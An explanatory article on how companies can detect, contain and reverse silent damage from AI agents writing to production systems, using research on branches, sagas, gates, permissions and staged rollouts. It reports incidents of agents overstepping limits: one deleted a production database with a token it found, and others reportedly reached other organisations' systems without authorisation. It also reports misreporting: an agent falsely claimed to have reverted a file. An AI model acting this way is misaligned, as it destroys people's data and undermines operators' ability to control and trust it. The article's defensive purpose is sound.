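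Exact rules tend to produce fewer false alarms. The scan for exempt customers who were charged tax would produce one only if a certificate record was out of date or the customer had a legitimate reason to pay tax. False alarms from less exact checks often come from a few sources that developers can remove. In T2C's evaluation on ZooKeeper, nearly all of the 403 false alarms came from checks based on two tests.

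## Can the damage be contained and undone?

A nightly scan can list the customers with a wrong tax category, but someone still has to correct the category and everything computed from it. This is much easier if the company prepared for it before the agent made the change. The four main ways to prepare, from strongest to weakest, are to have the agent work on a separate branch of the data, have it make changes inside a transaction, take snapshots, and pair each step with an action that cancels it. All four work well if someone knows that a change was wrong, but much less well otherwise.

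### Branches

A branch is a separate, writable version of a database that starts with the database's current contents. The agent works on the branch, a person or program checks the result, and the database then merges the changes into the live data or discards them. A branch doesn't need a full copy of the data. For example, *Zeta-Lite* (2026) describes a small database for web browsers in which a new branch is just a marked point in the history of changes.

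*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to sort a company's customers into loyalty tiers. The agent adds an empty tier column on one branch of the database, then fills it in on a second branch that starts from the first. A test query shows almost every customer in the lowest tier. The agent returns to the first branch, starts a third from it and tries other thresholds there. This time the tests pass, and only the third branch reaches the live database.

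If the supplier's agent had changed the charity's country on a branch of the database, the tax rule would have run there. Comparing the branch with the live database would have shown both the new country and the change made by the tax rule, and the supplier could have rejected them before they affected any invoice. But a reviewer would see the same two changes for every customer who moves, and would usually be right to approve them. Unless a check covers exemption certificates, merging the branch would copy the damage into the live data.

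A database branch also leaves out other systems that a hidden workflow reaches. The live data keeps changing while the agent works, so merging the branch can overwrite those changes unless the merge detects conflicts.

Current databases are also slow at some branching operations. Ang and colleagues compared several databases, including Neon and Dolt. Neon read and wrote data at almost normal speed, but took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch between branches. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Some of the test workloads create thousands of branches for a single task, so a supplier that opens one branch per support ticket would have less trouble. No other users were changing the data during the tests, so the results don't show how well merging works on a busy system.

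### Transactions

A transaction groups several writes so that they take effect together or not at all. If a program crashes after taking €40 from one account and before adding it to another, the database restores the first account. This prevents half-finished work, but the database can still commit writes that are wrong. If the tax rule is a trigger, the database committed the charity's new country and new tax category in the same transaction.

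*Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a stricter condition for agents. Their work commits only if it meets the task's requirements and preserves every invariant, and otherwise the system reverses it. The supplier's tool could apply this as follows:

1. It begins a transaction and changes the country to Germany.
2. The tax rule runs and sets the category to "standard".
3. The tool searches for customers with a valid certificate and a category other than "exempt".
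4. It finds the charity and cancels the transaction, which restores both values.

Someone has to write the search in the third step, and it would miss any workflow that runs after the transaction has ended.

The limit on detection described earlier applies here too. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a safeguard can't reliably decide whether to commit a change if everything it observes would be the same whether the change was harmful or harmless.

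Long tasks are also hard to run as a single transaction, because an open transaction can make other users wait for the records it has locked, and an agent may need minutes or hours to finish. Many tools therefore commit after every call, so a rollback after a later failure can't undo the earlier steps.

### Snapshots and the silent period

A snapshot is a copy of stored data at one moment. Restoring it reverses even changes that nobody knows about, if the snapshot is older than the damage. Storage costs money, so companies usually delete snapshots after a fixed period.

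Let *D* be the silent period, *a* the age of the newest snapshot when the damage occurs, and *R* the retention time. By the time someone notices the damage, that snapshot is *D* + *a* old, so it still exists only if

*D* + *a* < *R*

Every snapshot taken after the damage contains it. In the charity's case, the silent period was 30 days. If the supplier took a snapshot every midnight and kept each for 14 days, the last clean one, from the start of 10 March, would have expired on 24 March, 16 days before the bookkeeper complained. With a retention time of 35 days, it would have lasted until 14 April, five days after the complaint. Recovering the personal assistant's 327 empty notes would have required about five months of snapshots.

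Even if a clean snapshot survives, restoring it discards every valid change made since it was taken. If the supplier's staff, customers and programs make 2,000 changes a day, restoring a 30-day-old snapshot to correct one tax category would discard 60,000 changes.

A snapshot also has to include everything that must stay consistent. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes test environments for coding agents in which a rollback restores the files but not the running programs. The programs then continue with out-of-date information about the files. Restoring only the programs causes the opposite mismatch. If a company restores its database but not the agent's notes, the agent may treat work that the restore erased as complete.

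### Sagas

A single transaction or snapshot can't cover a task that involves several organisations. A saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987, divides such a task into steps that take effect immediately. It pairs each step with a compensating action meant to cancel the step's effect. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

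*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses the example of a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne that requires five bookings. The table, which uses invented fees, shows what happens if the third booking fails.

| Action | Result | Bookings held afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| *T*₁: book the flight to Berlin | confirmed | flight |
| *T*₂: book the Berlin hotel | confirmed | flight, hotel |
| *T*₃: book the train to Cologne | error, no seats | flight, hotel |
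| *C*₂: cancel the hotel | cancelled for a €30 fee | flight |
| *C*₁: cancel the flight | cancelled for an €80 fee | none |

The system never tries to book the Cologne hotel or the return flight. The traveller has no useless bookings but has lost €110, so the saga has reached an acceptable state without restoring the original one.

The compensating actions ran only because the third step reported an error. If the train company had confirmed a seat for the wrong day, the saga would have booked the Cologne hotel and the flight home, and no compensating action would have run.

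A compensating action can itself miss silent damage. The obvious way to cancel the charity's change of country is to set it back to Austria. But that triggers the tax rule again, which resets the category to Austria's default. If that default is also "standard", the result is:

| | Country | Tax category |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's write | Austria | exempt |
| After the write | Germany | standard |
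| After the compensating action | Austria | standard |

The compensating action returns a success message, and reading back the country seems to confirm that it worked. Whoever wrote the action could restore the exemption only if they knew about the second change or had a record of the old values.

### Effects outside the system

Some effects have no real compensating action. Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that nobody can make a recipient unread an email. The supplier can send the charity a corrected invoice, but it can't remove the wrong one from the bookkeeper's files.

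The usual precaution is to hold back effects that cannot be undone until the rest of the task has succeeded. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for agents' tools. In their example of booking a holiday, the reservations go through at once because the agent can cancel them, but the confirmation email waits until the task is complete.

They tested several methods on tasks that ended in failure, in which any email the agent sent would be wrong.

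| Method | Wrong emails sent in 500 trials |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and repeat the work | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly classified | 300 |

The saga usually acted after the email had been sent. Two older methods also sent no wrong emails, but they required more code for each tool. The last row shows how much the results depend on how the developer classifies the effects.

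Each of these failed tasks gave some sign of trouble, such as a timeout, a tool error or a rejected check. The charity's billing run gave none, so Atomix would have released the invoice. Holding invoices for a day would help only if someone ran a check during that day, such as the scan for exempt customers.

### Rollback systems for agents

*GoEX* (2024) was an early proposal to let agents act first and have the user check the result afterwards, with a way to undo the action or at least confine the damage. The user's check is the weak point when damage is silent, because the result looks correct.

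Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems, including rescheduling a Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay and getting guests to a wedding after a traffic accident. Some language models forgot constraints when they replanned. Claude 3.7's plan, for example, left the oven unattended. SagaLLM stores the constraints and past actions outside the model, which helped it produce consistent plans. The tests did not involve undoing changes to a live system, so they provide little evidence about repairing damaged records.

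Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, tested undo on simulated cloud services that already had faults. One agent attempts a repair, and an undo agent reverses it if the service gets worse. They measure the severity of a state *s* as

*μ*(*s*) = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*

where *A* is the number of alerts, *V* the number of broken service agreements, *L* the number of unhealthy machines, and the *w*s are weights. STRATUS keeps a repair if severity has not risen by the end. In one example, a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 30, so the undo agent returns the service to 15.

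With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, STRATUS solved nine of 13 problems when it undid each failed attempt before retrying. It solved three when it retried without undoing, and two with a single attempt. The sample is small, but a plausible explanation is that a failed repair can leave the next attempt with a worse starting point.

The charity's wrong tax category causes no alerts, broken agreements or unhealthy machines, so it would not change this severity score and STRATUS would keep the change. STRATUS's guarantee also assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly, which the paper acknowledges is difficult for application data and outside effects.

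In Atomix's main test of recovery, each tool call in a simulated shop had a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leftover effects, and a method that returned to a checkpoint completed 16. Most other methods completed at most two. The faults were failed, delayed or repeated calls, so the test didn't cover writes that succeed but break a business rule. Mohammadi and colleagues leave such rules to an optional check before the changes become final.

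Cordon makes local changes in a separate copy and holds outside effects in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows, as when an agent summarises a log containing a secret key and then prepares to post the summary in a team chat. Cordon stopped all 45 harmful workflows in its evaluation, compared with 14 for methods based on existing safeguards. However, it can't reliably stop a violation that leaves no trace in what it observes. Its rollbacks took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, so almost all the delay in undoing silent damage comes from noticing it.

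*POLAR* (2026) criticises SagaLLM and STRATUS because people can audit a rollback only after it has run. It proposes estimating an action's reversibility and side effects before the agent acts. The estimate comes from a formal description of how things in the system relate to each other, so it would help the charity only if that description included the tax rule.

Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents that store information between sessions and found rollback in only 27. That count combines restoring a stored fact, cancelling a partly finished workflow and reversing an outside effect such as a payment, though reversing outside effects is rarer still. The survey also found that memory systems with checkpoints do not link those checkpoints to the decisions that a bad record influenced. If an agent stores the wrong delivery address and uses it for a month, restoring the correct address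 does not bring back the parcels already sent.

### What the PocketOS agent could reach

The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 shows why backups need to be out of the agent's reach. PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, before the company got its data back. A coding agent working in a test environment ran into a credentials problem and chose to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete production data at Railway, the hosting company.

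One call deleted the database along with the backups stored in the same volume. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. After the company restored it, customers who had joined during those three months were missing from the database, although the payment service Stripe was still billing them. Crane spent a day helping rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

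Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had access to the whole account. Crane had complained that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replies that they existed, but admits that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could cancel them, but the interface the agent used deleted the volume immediately.

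Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), which quotes Crane's confirmation of 27 April. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. He does not say which copy Railway restored, but the recovery was possible only because the agent's call had not erased every copy. The agent's instructions already forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested, but they had not protected the data.

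Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to all deletions. That would have been enough here, because Crane noticed the loss and contacted the company within ten minutes. The delay would not help with a tax category that stays wrong for 30 days. Off-site backups would not help either, because each new one would include the wrong category, and the last clean one might expire before anyone complained. Quiet corruption is therefore often harder to reverse than a deleted database, even when it affects far less data.

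### Repairing only what is wrong

If the supplier still has a clean snapshot, it doesn't have to replace the live database with it. It can repair the damage as follows:

1. It restores the snapshot as a separate copy.
2. It lists customers with a valid certificate whose category was "exempt" then and is different now.
3. It checks the change history to confirm that the tax rule made each change, and not a member of staff.
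4. It sets those categories back to "exempt" in the live database.
5. It cancels the wrong invoices, issues new ones and recalculates any reports that used them.

This keeps the 60,000 other changes. The supplier could repair the category without a snapshot, because the certificate shows what the value should be. The lost opt-out from marketing emails is harder to repair. Nothing else in the current record shows that the customer withdrew consent, so the company has to find an old copy or a log, or ask the customer.

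When nobody knows which write caused the damage, an agent could use branches to find it, as Ang and colleagues describe. It starts from a clean copy, replays the first 500 of 1,000 logged transactions and tests the result. If the test fails, the damaging transaction is among those 500, so the agent starts again and replays only the first 250. Halving the range each time takes about ten branches (log₂ 1,000). The method requires a complete log, a clean starting point and a test that detects the damage. The damage must also persist, or a later transaction could hide it.

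Vanlightly argues that an agent with a false picture of the system may not reliably repair its own mistakes. If the supplier's agent had only its original tool responses, it would probably change the country back to Austria and report that the problem was solved. With the change history and the text of the tax rule, it would at least have the information needed to correct the category instead.

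## What should be in place before an agent may write to a production system?

Damage can be repaired only after someone notices it, so it is better to stop a bad write before it reaches live data. The safeguard with the best experimental evidence is the gate, a fixed program that checks each proposed write.

### Gates

Reddy and colleagues define a gate as a function of the tool, its arguments and the current state:

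*g*(tool, arguments, state) → allow or reject

If the gate rejects a cancellation, for example, the tool never runs. The agent receives the reason and can try something else. The gate uses no language model, so the same request in the same state always gets the same result.

The researchers added four gates to the simulated airline, with these results:

| Agent's model | Runs with and without gates | Success without gates | Success with gates |
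|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, new random seeds | 750 each | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 each | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The GPT-5.2 result is less certain, because the researchers did not repeat the experiment and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. With gpt-4o-mini, the gates also made the agent more consistent. It completed 13 of the 50 tasks in all five attempts with the gates, compared with four tasks without them.

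About four-fifths of gpt-4o-mini's gain in the first test came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other 24 could have been chance. The gates therefore probably caused most of the improvement. But Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on the same tasks throughout, and did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well.

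A gate can also block legitimate writes. The researchers compared each blocked write with the correct solution to the task. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 blocks stopped legitimate changes. Even a correct block doesn't guarantee that the agent will complete the task. In one task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

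If a gate crashed, the test system logged the error and let the write through. This keeps a faulty gate from halting all work but also removes the protection until someone reads the log. Blocking writes that nobody can undo would be safer when the gate fails.

Gates add little where tools already enforce their own rules. In the simulated shop, 40 of 64 runs succeeded without a gate and 37 with one. The difference could be chance, although a bug in the gate also blocked some corrected retries. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a gate that checked the format of calls blocked nothing in 200 tasks.

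A gate also can't enforce a rule that nobody has written down. The supplier's agent proposed a change of country, which broke no rule by itself. To stop it, the gate would have had to refer such changes to staff when the customer has an exemption certificate. Someone who knew enough to write that check could have corrected the tax rule instead.

A gate, too, can check only what it can read, so it can't check a refund against a bank's records without access to them. Another user may also change the record between the check and the write, so both should run in the same transaction, or the write should succeed only if the record's version number hasn't changed since the check.

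### Permissions and protected files

Unlike a gate, which checks each write, limits on an agent's permissions rule out whole classes of writes in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires, with credentials that expire when the task is complete. The PocketOS agent could not have used an expired token.

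Narrow permissions can also turn silent damage into an error. If an agent may change only the phone number in a customer record, an attempt to replace the whole record fails, and the customer's opt-out from marketing emails is preserved. In PostgreSQL, a trigger normally runs with the permissions of the account that made the write. If the tax rule were such a trigger and the agent's account had no access to the tax table, the database would have rejected the change of country, along with every harmless change of country. Blocking harmless changes is the main drawback of narrow permissions, and companies are tempted to grant broad access to avoid the delays.

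Control files also need write protection, because instructions are not enough. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without modifying any existing code. The agent changed the project's configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then claimed to have reverted the file, but the changes were still there. If the agent's account had lacked write access to that file, the first attempt to change it would have returned an error.

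This protection also works for files with a second meaning, such as HEARTBEAT.md, but a person then has to make any legitimate changes to them. The six agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs either, and that a person approve any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

### Human approval

A person can recognise a forbidden or unusual write that no gate covers, but reviewing every write takes a lot of time. If agents make 10,000 writes a day and each review takes two minutes, reviewing them all takes 333 hours, and reviewing one in a hundred takes a little over three hours.

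The agencies recommend deciding which actions need approval based on their likely impact and how easily they can be reversed. The system's designers or operators should decide this, not the agent. A change of country would probably rank as low risk, and a reviewer who saw only "Austria → Germany" would approve it. The reviewer also needs to see what else the write will change.

Reviewers may also approve too readily. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Singapore's framework for AI agents recommends that companies allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. It also recommends regular audits in addition to approval. The six-agency guidance gives no figures for how many bad writes reviewers catch.

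Waiting for approval also gives other users time to change the record, so the tool should check the record's version again afterwards.

### Rehearsal in a copy

Making the change in a copy of the system and comparing the copy before and after makes it easier to find hidden workflows and files with a second meaning. The copy must contain the production system's automatic rules. Gupta and colleagues compared their ServiceNow benchmark with eight earlier ones and found that none of those included complex workflows. A good score on a benchmark without complex workflows is weak evidence that an agent is safe in a system with thousands of rules.

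The copy also needs realistic data, which for the supplier must include exempt customers. The researchers used ServiceNow's free developer edition, which is automatically filled with invented records.

A rehearsal on a copy of the system can miss lost updates, because nobody else is changing the copy. It also can't fully test effects outside the system, since the copy must not send real emails or refunds. The company has to pay for the copy, protect any personal data in it and update it whenever a rule changes.

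The agent may also act differently when it repeats a task. When Kraishan ran the same task twice with no injected fault, both runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. So after a successful rehearsal, applying the exact writes that staff have checked is safer than letting the agent repeat the task on the live system.

### Fault injection

Rehearsals usually run under good conditions, so they don't test what an agent does when a tool fails. *ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2026) injected faults into simulated tools for scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, then used programs to check the final state. The 1,280 runs used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

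Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs when the only faults were timeouts and in 93.75% when tools refused calls for arriving too often. Changes to the wording of the request had a larger effect, with success falling from 96.9% to 88.1% when requests included irrelevant details or corrections partway through. Agents that reviewed their own failures recovered from 67% of faults, compared with 81% for a simpler design.

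These tests did not include the most dangerous kind of timeout, in which the tool runs but its reply is lost. The simulated timeouts returned an error without running the tool, so a retry could not repeat a write. To test for duplicate refunds, a company should also run the tool and then discard its reply. The checks must cover duplicates too. One travel check confirmed only the booking's status and the passenger's name, so it could have passed even if the agent had booked a second flight.

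Fault injection can reveal unsafe retries and overlooked errors before live data is at risk, but it doesn't itself block any damage. Model calls across all 1,280 runs cost less than $10, so most of the expense is probably in building the simulated tools and checks.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose each run has a probability *p* of causing damage. The chance of seeing no damage in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

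(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the damage rate | Damaging writes this still allows in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

If one of 3,000 runs causes damage, the bound rises to about 1 in 630, and the company would need about 4,700 runs in total to bring it back to 1 in 1,000. *ReliabilityBench* used 1,280 runs, which would have supported a bound of only about 1 in 430 even if none had failed. Aayush Gupta acknowledges that rare failures may require more than 10,000 runs.

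The price depends on the model and the task. Sonnet 4.5 with database logs cost $3.60 per task on ServiceNow, so 3,000 runs at that rate would cost $10,800.

The bound applies only to damage the checks can detect. If they catch 60% of damaging writes, the company needs 5,000 clean runs instead of 3,000. If they don't cover tax categories, no number of runs will reveal an error there.

The runs must also resemble the agent's real work. Repeating 50 tasks 60 times each gives 3,000 runs, but if none of the 50 involves an exempt customer, the tax rule will never cause damage in the test. A random sample of real requests avoids this bias, though it may include few rare cases. The supplier should also test exempt customers deliberately and exclude those results from its estimate of the overall rate.

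### Rolling out in stages

The six agencies recommend giving an agent more access and independence in steps, and taking them away again after failures. For the supplier, the steps might be:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | propose changes for staff to make | 300 proposals with no damaging change |
| 2 | make changes in a test copy | 3,000 clean runs |
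| 3 | change phone numbers in the live system, with staff checking each result | 3,000 clean writes |
| 4 | change countries too, with staff checking each result | 3,000 clean writes and a full billing cycle after the last one |
| 5 | make both kinds of change, with staff checking a random sample | none, but the checks continue |

The billing cycle matters because damage can go unnoticed until billing runs. If the agent makes 100 country changes a day, it makes about 3,000 in a month, and the latest ones have not yet affected an invoice. Unless a check covers tax categories directly, a write shouldn't count as harmless until billing has run and someone has compared the invoices with the customers' certificates.

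A new model, tool or business rule changes the conditions the agent was tested under, so the old bound may no longer hold. Restarting the whole rollout each time would be slow. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the second stage automatically and go back to checking live writes more closely for a while.

### What guidance and law require

Official guidance for agents covers logging and oversight in some detail, but it is mostly advice. The agencies' joint document recommends comprehensive logs, live monitoring and human approval for high-impact actions. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now. Its closest reference to hidden workflows is in an appendix, which advises owners to understand what processes a component may trigger. That is sensible but hard to do in a system with thousands of business rules.

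In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to log the outcomes of an agent's actions as well as the actions themselves. Logging outcomes is important for detecting silent damage because a log of actions by the supplier's agent would contain only the change of country. Singapore's framework, according to Mayer Brown, recommends logging an agent's planning and limiting its write access to databases.

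The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main relevant duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such a system, to keep its logs for at least six months and to assign competent people to oversee it. An agent that corrects billing records would probably not count as high-risk.

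Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires an AI system's provider, usually the company that developed it, to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to property and violations of fundamental rights. The provider must normally report immediately after establishing a likely link between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. Deadlines are shorter for deaths and some other incidents.

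Damage found late is still covered, because the 15 days start when the damage becomes known, not when the faulty write happens. The Act also covers harm that a system causes indirectly, and it allows an incomplete first report, which helps when the cause is still unknown. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect later investigation of the cause.

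But most silent damage would not be serious enough to report. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the European Commission's draft guidance assesses property damage partly by how permanent it is, and a supplier can correct a wrong invoice, for example. The draft also passes the provider's obligations to a deployer who cannot reach the provider, which includes getting no answer within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

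Article 73's reporting duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect before then.

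### Wide autonomy or strict limits?

The case for wide autonomy is that most writes are harmless and many mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose agents make 10,000 writes and ten cause damage. If each damaging write takes five hours to find and repair, the total is 50 hours, whereas reviewing every write beforehand would take 333 hours. Strict limits also block useful work, as the baggage gate did.

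That calculation assumes that someone notices the damage quickly and can reverse it. If the damage spreads for weeks and each case takes 50 hours to repair, repairs total 500 hours. Reviewing every write is then worthwhile if reviewers catch most of the mistakes. Even expert organisations may not notice damage quickly. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' production systems in three incidents, one of which went undetected for months.

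How much autonomy an agent should have can depend on the kind of write. Wide autonomy is reasonable for changing phone numbers if the tool changes only that field and keeps the old value. Refunds and deletions of legal records justify a gate and a reviewer because they are hard to reverse. Sorting writes correctly is difficult. The supplier would probably have grouped a change of country with a change of phone number unless someone had read the tax rule or rehearsed the change with an exempt customer.
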